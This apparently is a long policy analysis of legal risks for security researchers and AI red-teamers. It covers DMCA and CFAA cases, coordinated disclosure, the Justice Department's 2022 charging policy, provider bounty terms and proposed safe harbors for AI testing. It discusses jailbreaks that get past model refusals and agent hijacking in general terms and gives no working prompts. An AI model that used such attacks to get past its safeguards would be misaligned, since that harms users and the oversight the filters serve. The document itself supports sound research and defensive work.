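In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a recording industry project, invited the public to try to break technologies it planned to use to prevent copying. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, defeated its digital watermarks, patterns hidden in a recording that devices read to determine what the user may do with it. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*, published by EFF, the digital-rights group that represented him, Felten sent the team's paper on the attacks to Verance, a company whose watermark he had broken, on March 31, 2001. Within ten days, Verance and the recording industry had both sent him threatening letters. The industry claimed that a paper explaining how to defeat a watermark was itself a circumvention device banned by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It also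 wrote to the researchers' universities and the sponsors of the workshop where Felten was going to speak. The team withdrew the paper a day before the talk.

Felten asked a federal court to declare that he could publish. The industry then promised not to sue, he presented the paper that August, and the court dismissed his case in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the government had told the court that scientists studying such technologies were not subject to the statute. Felten accepted that assurance and did not appeal, though he would have preferred an enforceable ruling. The industry had invited the attack and then objected to publication, so someone who attacks an AI model by invitation should also check what she may say about it.

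Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, went to jail under the same statute. He was the lead engineer on a program sold by his employer, ElcomSoft, that Adobe considered a tool for bypassing the locks on electronic books. FBI agents arrested him at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas on July 16, 2001. According to EFF, he spent three weeks in custody before being released on $50,000 bail, and he later faced charges that carried up to 25 years in prison. That December, prosecutors let him go home in return for his testimony in the case against ElcomSoft.

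A jury acquitted Elcomsoft a year later, according to EFF's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case* (2002). Out-Law News reported that the jurors thought the program violated the statute. They acquitted because they doubted that a Russian company had knowingly broken a law that the jurors themselves found confusing. An American researcher who has read the statute could hardly use that defense.

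In July 2005 Cisco and Internet Security Systems (ISS) sued Michael Lynn over copyright, trade secrets and a nondisclosure agreement, as Freedom to Tinker's *Cisco Claims Its Product is a Trade Secret* (2005) recounts. While working for ISS, Lynn had found a way to run his own programs on Cisco's routers, the devices that direct internet traffic, which many experts had thought impossible. Under pressure from Cisco, ISS withdrew his talk at the Black Hat security conference, and Cisco employees tore the presentation out of the printed proceedings. The companies sued after Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway.

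He settled within about a day, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005). He gave up his materials and agreed never to spread the information again, though he could still legally study Cisco's products. His lawyer, Jennifer Granick, explained the settlement by saying that Cisco had "a gazillion dollars" and her client was unemployed.

Cisco said in its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) that it objected to how Lynn had disclosed the flaw, outside "established industry practices", not to his finding it. Moss (2005), the founder of Black Hat, wrote in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* that he wanted companies to publish a disclosure process with clear points of contact and follow it. He also credited Lynn's talk with getting thousands of routers patched.

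In the 2008 dispute over the Boston subway, three MIT students were unable to give a conference talk, although a judge doubted that such a talk was a "transmission" under the CFAA. The students had offered to share their results with the transit authority beforehand, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Court Lifts Gag Order On MIT Students*. The authority sued and obtained a ten-day gag order that lasted through the conference. But The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, pointed out that the authority's own public court filings contained enough detail for someone to repeat the attack. On August 19 a second judge refused to extend the order for five months, according to ABA Journal's *Judge Sides With MIT Students, Lifts Gag Order in Transit Case*. After the authority dropped the suit, the students agreed to help it improve its fare system.

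In 2010 Daniel Spitler noticed that an AT&T website returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the serial number of the iPad's SIM card. He wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Andrew Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. Federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged Auernheimer with identity fraud and with conspiring to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and showed the jury chat logs in which the men had discussed ways to profit. The jury convicted him in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

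The Third Circuit threw out Auernheimer's conviction in 2014, after he had served more than a year, because neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey, where he was tried. The court did not decide whether collecting unprotected data violates the CFAA. In a footnote, it noted that prosecutors had offered no evidence that the program used to collect the data got past a password or other code-based barrier.

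In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri education website included teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code it sent to visitors' browsers. The newspaper told the state and delayed its story until officials had fixed the problem. Governor Mike Parson nevertheless called Renaud a hacker and demanded a criminal investigation, citing a state law against tampering with computer data. Emails released later showed that education officials had first planned to thank the newspaper. In February 2022 a county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

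### Evidence that legal threats deter research

Six famous cases do not show how often legal risk stops researchers from testing. When the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed a DMCA exemption for security research in 2014, it told the Copyright Office that supporters had offered very little evidence of researchers declining to test. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) set out to measure the effect of legal risk in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*.

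Their team worked with two professors and two independent researchers, who asked 75 consumer technology companies for permission to test one product each. The team excluded companies that might never have received the request and those it had stopped corresponding with, usually because the company insisted on a phone call. Of the remaining 53 companies, 15 gave permission, five refused, ten never reached a decision and 23 did not reply. The professors got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from two of 20. All but two of the companies that agreed set conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published results.

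Only four researchers made requests, so factors other than university affiliation could explain part of the gap. But recruiting them was difficult. Three others agreed to take part and then withdrew, two because they feared that companies would retaliate.

The team also surveyed 110 researchers from mailing lists about software flaws. About half had feared legal action over their work, 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been sued. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them to avoid a particular target. One respondent "sat on a vuln for a decade", and others published anonymously. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the results contradict the claim that the evidence of deterrence was only a few anecdotes, though they also show that most respondents did not let legal risk decide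 what they studied.

Legal threats against security researchers have continued. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, found that half had received at least one. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents. They chose people who had experienced legal risk, so their study describes the effects of threats but cannot show how common threats are.

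Some of the security researchers interviewed for *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) had stopped reporting flaws and kept them secret. Three said that someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their collection of flaws and their silence, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), an account of the study by the advocacy group disclose.io. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas report that their interviewees named contract law as a risk far more often than any hacking statute. Tester A is in a similar position, since he has good answers to a hacking charge but has plainly broken his provider's terms.

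### Promises published in advance

Security researchers used to argue about whether to publish a flaw immediately to force the company to fix it, or tell only the company, which might do nothing. The usual compromise became coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A fixed deadline gives the company a reason to act and the researcher a date after which she can publish.

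CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies coordinate, urges companies not to require nondisclosure agreements. Many people who find flaws will not report them if they have to sign one.

In January 2013 the Dutch government's cybersecurity center issued guidelines that encouraged organizations to publish a disclosure policy and promise not to go to the police if a researcher followed it. In return, the researcher should take no more data than needed to prove the flaw and avoid methods such as installing malware or guessing passwords by brute force. The guidelines suggested 60 days for fixing software and six months for hardware.

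Hacking remained illegal under the Dutch guidelines, and prosecutors could still bring a case. That March, the prosecution service told prosecutors to ask whether the hacker had served an important public interest, gone further than necessary or ignored a less intrusive option. In 2020 the service decided not to punish Victor Gevers, a researcher who said he had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account, because he had acted responsibly. This approach depends on prosecutors' judgment, unlike the later Belgian and Portuguese laws, but it let the Netherlands act without waiting for legislation.

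American companies relied more on bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. Bounties also give researchers permission to look for flaws, within limits the company sets. The Open Technology Institute describes bounties partly as a response to open markets where criminals and governments pay well for unreported flaws.

In April 2016 the Defense Department ran the first federal bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon. More than 1,400 people registered to attack a few of its public websites, and they found 138 valid flaws in under a month. The department spent about $150,000, half of it on rewards. It restricted who could enter the bounty, but that November it published a standing policy that lets anyone report flaws in its public websites.

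In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also required civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies within 180 days. Each agency had to treat good-faith testing under its policy as authorized and promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over it. It could not limit reporting to American citizens or require people to identify themselves. It could ask a researcher to wait before publishing, but only for a reasonable time.

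Early bounty terms often left researchers legally exposed, because a company could invite attacks in one document and forbid them in its terms of service. From 2018, disclose.io offered standard wording that any company could copy. A company that adopts the wording authorizes the research under hacking and anti-circumvention laws and waives any conflicting terms of service. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher who followed the company's policy, the company also promises to make it known that she did.

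A company has to give permission before the test. In 2016 two men copied data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, paid them $100,000 through the company's bounty program and had them sign a nondisclosure agreement. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2025 and rejected the argument that the agreement had authorized the intrusion after the fact.

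### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

Under the charging policy in the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the manual chapter on the CFAA, good-faith security research must meet three conditions:

- She accesses a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- She works in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
- She uses what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

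The department took this definition from the Copyright Office's 2021 recommendations on DMCA exemptions. The definition excludes people who look for flaws to extort the owner, even if they call it research. Auernheimer would have struggled to qualify, because he and Spitler collected far more addresses than they needed to prove the flaw and gave them to a news site. Renaud's conduct fits much better, but he faced a state investigation, and state prosecutors do not have to follow the department's manual.

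Other parts of the policy may help tester A more because they apply regardless of why he was testing. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access just for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public, including one where people can register without human approval. They must also show that code or configuration, not just a contract, divides the computer into areas. Finally, they must show that the defendant entered an area he was unconditionally barred from, and tester A stayed in his own account.

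A prosecutor could answer that the chatbot's filter is code that marks off forbidden output. The policy says a technological barrier does not have to be impenetrable, so even a weak filter could help prove that Tester A knew a limit existed. He also loses this protection if the provider sends him a clear written notice revoking his access.

The policy also requires prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the section advises against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it. A defense lawyer who learns of an investigation early can therefore try to persuade the section's specialists to advise against charges before an indictment.

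The Department of Justice does not appear to have withdrawn the policy. The manual chapter is still dated May 2022, and in 2026 *Above the Parapets* recommended the policy as a model for other law enforcement agencies. The department has archived its press release announcing the policy, with a warning that the information may be outdated, but the manual has no such warning.

A future attorney general could still rewrite the chapter without asking Congress. Researchers told Park and Thomas's team that they doubted recent improvements would last, since many depend on non-binding guidance.

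### What carries over to AI

Like software companies, a model developer can publish terms listing the tests it permits, open a channel for reports, and judge testers by what they do instead of who they are. Judging them by their conduct would help independent researchers most, since companies rarely answered them in the 2017 study. But some standard conditions for software research suit chatbots better than others.

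| Usual condition for software research | Applied to a hosted chatbot |
|---|---|
| Use only your own accounts and data | Works without change |
| Report through the published channel | Works if the channel accepts reports about content |
| Stop once you have shown that the flaw exists | Prevents a tester from measuring how often a jailbreak succeeds |
| Delete the data you obtained | Works for personal data, but other outputs may be the only evidence |
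| Wait for a fix before you publish | May never end, because there may be no complete fix |

The reporting channel matters because companies can exclude the flaws that many red teamers look for. When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, it did not accept reports about the content of a model's answers, such as jailbreaks that made the model say harmful things.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where security specialists, lawyers and officials asked how far existing practice could cover AI. Musser and colleagues recommended extending that practice and saw no need at the time to amend hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI. But the workshop met in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and its examples were mostly attacks that fool image or voice recognition, corrupt training data or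 recover private information. Such attacks resemble ordinary security flaws more than tester A's vaccine article does.

### Where models differ from software

A software researcher can usually prove a flaw harmlessly. To show that she can run any program on someone's computer, she might open its calculator. A chatbot tester often can't do the same, because a model that answers a mild request may still refuse a dangerous one. If merely possessing the output is a crime, as with sexual images of children, a tester who keeps the most convincing evidence risks prosecution. A software safe harbor copied word for word would not cover that crime.

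Many models can share a flaw. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere used open-weight models to find strings of characters that got past refusals, some of which also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They told the companies before publishing. Similarly, after researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors in 2017, manufacturers and operating system companies worked on fixes for months before the public learned of them.

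Coordination is therefore possible, but permission is harder to arrange. A tester who finds a jailbreak in one company's model needs permission from each competitor to test it on theirs. If she reports it only to the first company, the others stay vulnerable, and once she publishes, anyone can try it on all of them. No one can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

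Fixing a model is also less certain. Musser and colleagues explain that a fix may not be feasible, and that a developer may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive and make it worse at ordinary tasks. Developers may therefore leave a model with a known weakness online and reduce the risk in other ways, such as with filters. A 90-day deadline makes less sense if the jailbreak, perhaps slightly reworded, will still work after the deadline passes. A tester could instead publish what kind of request succeeded and how often, and withhold the prompt.

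Software is losing some of this advantage as AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. According to *Above the Parapets*, Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of them had been patched at the time. But each of those flaws can in principle be patched.

It can also be unclear whether a model has a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to confuse a facial recognition system, which could be an attack or just ordinary behavior. Developers likewise disagree about what a chatbot should refuse to write, so an answer that one company considers a jailbreak may be normal at another.

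Many of the harms that red teamers look for, such as bias, false medical advice and sexual content, do not threaten the security of a computer. Longpre and colleagues extend the Justice Department's definition to "safety research", which includes eliciting any behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. The department does not appear to have adopted that reading. Its definition requires that a researcher be looking for a security flaw. It mentions the "safety" of people who use an online service only when describing how she uses her results, so tester A cannot rely on that word alone. A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal a few lines of another customer's records therefore has a better claim to protection under the policy than tester A, who never accessed anyone's data.

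## Proposals for a safe harbor for AI testing

Since 2023, researchers, security companies and regulators have proposed ways to protect AI testers, including those whose findings are not security flaws. Their designs differ in five choices:

- who qualifies (anyone, or only people whom a company or an official has approved)
- what conduct the protection covers (security testing, or also tests for bias, dangerous advice and other forbidden output)
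- which liabilities it lifts (contract claims, hacking claims, criminal charges or account closure)
- who decides whether a tester met the conditions
- what the tester owes in return, usually a prompt report and a delay before publication

A safe harbor that covers every kind of flaw gives testers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith.

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. HackerOne (2026) offers standard terms that its customers can adopt. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wants governments to extend legal protection to independent AI red teaming, which they could do by broadening the exemptions in prosecutors' charging policies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a promise not to retaliate against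 outside evaluators.

| | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Wider US charging policy (proposed) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone for the legal promise, mainly registered researchers for the account promise | Anyone testing an adopter's AI systems | Anyone | Evaluators whom the provider accepts |
| Conduct | Testing for any output the usage policy forbids | Good-faith AI research within the program's scope | Good-faith research on AI flaws | Testing the most advanced models for large-scale risks |
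| Liabilities lifted | The company's civil claims, and account penalties | The company's legal claims, and some of its terms of service | Federal hacking charges | Legal and technical retaliation by the provider |
| Who decides | Independent reviewers, or a court | Both sides, guided by accepted practice | Prosecutors | No one named, though the EU's AI Office supervises |
| What the tester owes | A prompt report and, usually, 90 days' silence | Responsible disclosure | No fixed duty to report | Compliance with the provider's disclosure procedure |

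### Two promises from each company

A company can stop a study by suing the researcher or closing her account, and a promise not to do one doesn't prevent the other. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a legal safe harbor, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts.

The legal promise contains much the same authorization and waivers as disclose.io's standard wording for software research. The main change is to the scope, which would cover research into any behavior that the usage policy prohibits, as long as the researcher obeys the law and the company's disclosure rules. A researcher whose test exposed someone's personal data would have to stop, report the exposure and delete her copies.

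The technical promise is harder to design, because a provider has to decide what to do about an account during an apparent attack. The paper offers two solutions. In the first, universities, public bodies or nonprofits would choose the researchers. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the provider could trace misuse to that institution and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

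In the second, researchers would register their plans with the provider before testing, listing their affiliation, their timetable and the forbidden topics they meant to explore. If the provider's systems flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the plan and check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution and had followed the disclosure rules. If the provider still suspended the account, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

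This arrangement suits tester D, whose university could vouch for the team. Tester A would get less from it because the account promise, unlike the legal promise, depends partly on who he is and not only on how he behaves. The provider could suspend an unregistered account at once. Registration also interferes with research into whether a provider notices an attack, since the researcher would have to announce the attack beforehand.

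The paper's survey of seven companies shows that researchers had little legal protection in early 2024. The survey found no legal promise from Google, Inflection or Midjourney. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere each offered partial protection. Only OpenAI expressly covered academic research on model safety, a provision it added after reading a draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

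According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic had started paying for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons by February 2025. Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if the tester reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise.

### Reporting one flaw to several companies

In March 2025, many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. They counted harmful or biased behavior as flaws, along with security holes.

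The paper recommended three changes. Researchers would file a standard report that identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and estimates how common and severe it is. Providers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws and give the people who report them a safe harbor. A new coordination center would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

At present, researchers have to report a shared vulnerability to each affected organization themselves. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each organization separately, and promises never to restrict such reports. A center that passed reports on would save researchers this work and might know whom to contact, but it could not give them permission to try the jailbreak on each competitor's model.

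### HackerOne's standard terms

HackerOne runs vulnerability programs for other companies, so it can offer the same safe harbor wording to many of them at once. It introduced a general safe harbor for security research in 2022 and added a version for AI testing in January 2026. According to HackerOne's guide for customers, the AI version covers probing a model's behavior, bypassing its safety measures and eliciting unintended outputs. Tester A's conduct fits that description.

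The guide also says that a company should not have sole discretion to decide that research was in bad faith. It should try to agree with the researcher, and if they can't agree, both should look to best practice. The company also may not withdraw the protection because of a later disagreement. But HackerOne names no arbitrator, so a company that won't agree could still force the researcher to make her case in court, where she could at least cite a published standard.

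HackerOne turns on its general safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. After that, they can't turn it off without going through HackerOne. This makes a quiet withdrawal less likely, but may also make cautious legal departments slower to sign up.

The announced commitments include limited exemptions from terms of service but don't mention keeping a researcher's account open. A suspended researcher could argue that the company had waived the rule she broke, but that argument would protect her less than a promise to reinstate her.

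### A wider charging policy

HackerOne asked the Justice Department how the department's 2022 charging policy applies to AI, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The company wrote its own framework without waiting for further guidance.

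The department could fix much of this with a small edit to the policy, protecting good-faith testing for a "flaw in an AI system" as well as a "security flaw". The policy would then clearly cover tester A's attempt to expose a weakness in a chatbot. The department's computer crime section showed some support for the idea in 2024, when it told the Copyright Office that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs deserved an exemption from section 1201. That was under the Biden administration, and the current department does not appear to have adopted the position.

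The Hacking Policy Council would also apply the customs of software disclosure to what it calls AI misalignment. Companies would get time to fix a problem before it is published, and they would not retaliate against people who report one in good faith. Prosecutors can't require either practice, because a charging policy only governs which cases they bring.

The present policy also covers only one statute. Even a generous revision within that limit would not protect tester B from a charge over an abuse image or tester D from an export penalty. Pfefferkorn's proposed statute and Britain's defense for authorized testers address the abuse image charge, and the department could choose to extend its promise to other statutes.

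### What the main providers promise

The table dates each provider's terms because companies revise them often. It lists promises not to sue separately from rules on which reports a program accepts, since a company may decline to pay for a report without threatening the person who sent it.

| Provider | Safety and bias flaws | Jailbreaks | Promise not to sue | Promise about accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
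| Anthropic (May 2026) | Outside the public bounty | Outside the public bounty, but it welcomes reports by email | For research that it judges to be in good faith and within its policy | None in the policy |
| OpenAI (March and July 2026) | Some, mainly involving agents | Private programs only | Security and some model research (February 2025) | None in the program announcements |
| Google (July 2025) | Some attacks on models, such as extracting training data | Excluded | Security research (February 2025) | None known |
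| Meta (July 2025) | Privacy and security flaws only | Not covered | Security research, at Meta's discretion (February 2025) | None known |
| xAI (February 2026) | Reports by email | Reports by email | None in its security notice | None in its security notice |
| Cohere (February 2025) | Stress testing allowed | Allowed if the tester reports the output | None explicit | None known |

The entries for Google's and Meta's bounties come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Cohere entries and the legal promises dated February 2025 come from Stanford HAI.

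Anthropic's bounty policy makes a narrow promise. The company won't take legal action against someone who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The policy covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic separately invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail to reproduce them. Tester A could argue that a company that asks for such reports must expect people to jailbreak its models. But Anthropic's usage policy requires prior authorization, and an invitation to report jailbreaks does not clearly authorize anyone to attempt them.

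Even a security researcher has to meet demanding conditions. She must comply with all applicable laws, which makes the promise partly circular, because she needs it most when a company might accuse her of breaking a hacking law. She may not keep any data she collects. She may not tell anyone about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that she can, and the policy sets no deadline for an answer. Anthropic says it fully supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. The policy does protect her from later changes to its terms, since the old version still applies to flaws she has already reported.

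On May 7, Anthropic closed an older disclosure program and moved reports to its bounty program (Anthropic, 2026). HackerOne listed the older program as covered by its general safe harbor, although Anthropic's text reserved sole discretion, which HackerOne advises against. The AI safe harbor field is blank in the May records for both programs, so Anthropic does not appear to have adopted that safe harbor by then.

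OpenAI accepts a wider range of safety reports. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The bounty's scope includes text that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also includes ways of evading account bans, so a researcher can be paid for demonstrating something that might otherwise lead to a hacking claim against her.

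Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may consider other flaws that directly harm users and have a specific fix. Tester A's vaccine article would probably fail the second condition, because the company can't fix every rewording of a request. Neither OpenAI's list nor Google's mentions bias.

OpenAI prefers to handle jailbreaks through programs it controls. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on biological risks into a permanent private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a comparable program, run with HackerOne, for finding universal jailbreaks of filters the company had not yet released. Such programs authorize and pay participants, but the company still decides who tests and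 what the public learns.

xAI gave researchers an email address for jailbreaks in the security notice that it had posted by February 2026. The notice made no promise about lawsuits or accounts. It did tell bounty participants that they took part at their own risk and could recover no more than $200 from the company.

### What public rules require

The EU's code of practice goes further than any of these texts. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

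Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they may not train on an evaluator's prompts or results without permission. The duty does not apply to a model that is as safe as one already assessed.

They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. An evaluator keeps this protection if she:

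- does not intentionally disrupt the service without permission
- does not intentionally misuse confidential user data, and deletes any she obtains as soon as the law allows
- does not intentionally use her access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- does not use her findings to threaten anyone
- follows the company's published disclosure procedure

The company may not use that procedure to delay publication beyond 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A company with an open-ended rule like the one in Anthropic's bounty policy would therefore have trouble applying it to an evaluator under the code.

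This comes close to the pair of promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted, since "technical" retaliation should include closing an account. But it protects fewer people, because evaluators have to apply and be accepted. Tester A isn't covered if he simply opens a chat window. His subject may not qualify either, because the code focuses on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Tester D's work on chemical and biological weapons fits that focus well.

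Another weakness is that an evaluator probably could not sue to enforce the companies' commitments, because they are made to the European Commission's AI Office rather than in a contract with her. She could complain to the office, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The Act requires providers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but gives outsiders no general right to do it.

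European whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people, including contractors, from retaliation for reporting breaches they learn of through their work. That could help tester B if he worked in Europe, but not an outsider like tester A. The law does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information.

American rules mostly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. It protects employees who work on those risks and report serious dangers, but does not create a safe harbor for independent testers. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to a state office, but the law defines those incidents too narrowly to include an ordinary jailbreak.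 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates developers and does not appear to protect outsiders who test their models.

In July 2023, companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI judged in 2025 that they had kept this promise unevenly. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security and other weaknesses. Participants would have permission to test, but the plan did not propose a general protection for people who test without an invitation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers, but it does not appear to have become law.

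Stanford HAI argues that legislators should impose safe harbors if companies don't adopt them. It cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to data. The Act is a useful precedent for overriding a company's refusal, but providing data is a simpler duty than tolerating attacks. A law on AI testing would also have to specify how much disruption a provider must accept and when it may cut off a researcher.

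### Cover for misuse

Longpre and colleagues address providers' concern about fake researchers by making protection depend on what a person can show afterwards. A company could still sue someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud or never reported the jailbreak.

That answer is weaker for the account promise than for the legal promise. A provider that hesitates to suspend a registered account may give a dishonest user several more days with a dangerous model. Requiring an institution to vouch for each researcher reduces this risk but excludes people like tester A. A provider could instead suspend first and review quickly, which would interrupt honest work but not end it.

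Nobody has measured how often people would abuse such a system. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the trade-off needs more empirical study. Until someone studies it, the case for a broad legal promise is stronger than the case for unconditional account access.

### Company control over critics

A voluntary safe harbor lets an AI company set the rules for researchers who may criticize it. The company can choose friendly researchers, require them to keep their findings confidential, or decide that an embarrassing study was not done in good faith.

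Independent review, a ban on sole discretion and a fixed limit on delay would each remove some of this control. Longpre and colleagues also propose that companies promise not to use a conflict with their own interests as a reason to limit research. None of the providers' texts described above includes that promise.

Even an ideal safe harbor would leave some pressure on researchers. In a talk about the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said researchers also worry about their chances of getting jobs at the companies they test. A safe harbor can't make a company hire them, so more funding for testers outside the industry might ease that fear more than better legal wording would.

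### Criminal charges and other people's claims

A company's promise binds neither prosecutors nor third parties, so it leaves the worst penalties in place. Longpre and colleagues accept this and recommend that governments provide clear guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors for testing that produces illegal content. They note that guaranteed protection may need a statute.

A company's promise can still be useful, although the objection shows that it is incomplete. For tester A, the most likely consequences are a breach-of-contract claim and account closure, and the company controls both. The same promise could be harmful if a tester who elicits abuse images mistook it for permission to commit that crime.

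Companies can also lower the chance that others will pursue a researcher by keeping her identity confidential. GitHub promises not to give her name or contact details to a third party without her written permission. Anthropic's bounty policy makes a similar promise, with an exception for disclosures required by law, including by court order. Such a promise therefore helps most against a private complainant who has not yet gone to court.

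### A flood of poor reports

If companies protect and reward everyone who reports a strange answer, useless reports, many now written by AI, may overwhelm their staff. Anthropic closes theoretical or false reports from scanners and AI tools, and requires a working demonstration. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

OpenAI excluded model safety from its first bounty in 2023 because safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as it put it in program rules quoted by TechTarget. Its 2026 safety bounty shows that it now thinks some of them can be handled as discrete bugs.

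A company can solve most of this problem by separating legal protection from payment. It could promise not to sue anyone who tests responsibly, but pay only for serious, reproducible flaws. It would not have to answer every report in detail. The standard form proposed in the 2025 paper would also help staff sort reports and recognize duplicates.

Strict filters can exclude serious failures. A failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations can harm many people when millions use the model, but it would not meet OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents. Bias may appear only when a researcher compares hundreds of answers. A program that requires one dramatic example will miss it, so a safe harbor for bias research has to allow repeated testing and accept a statistical result as evidence.
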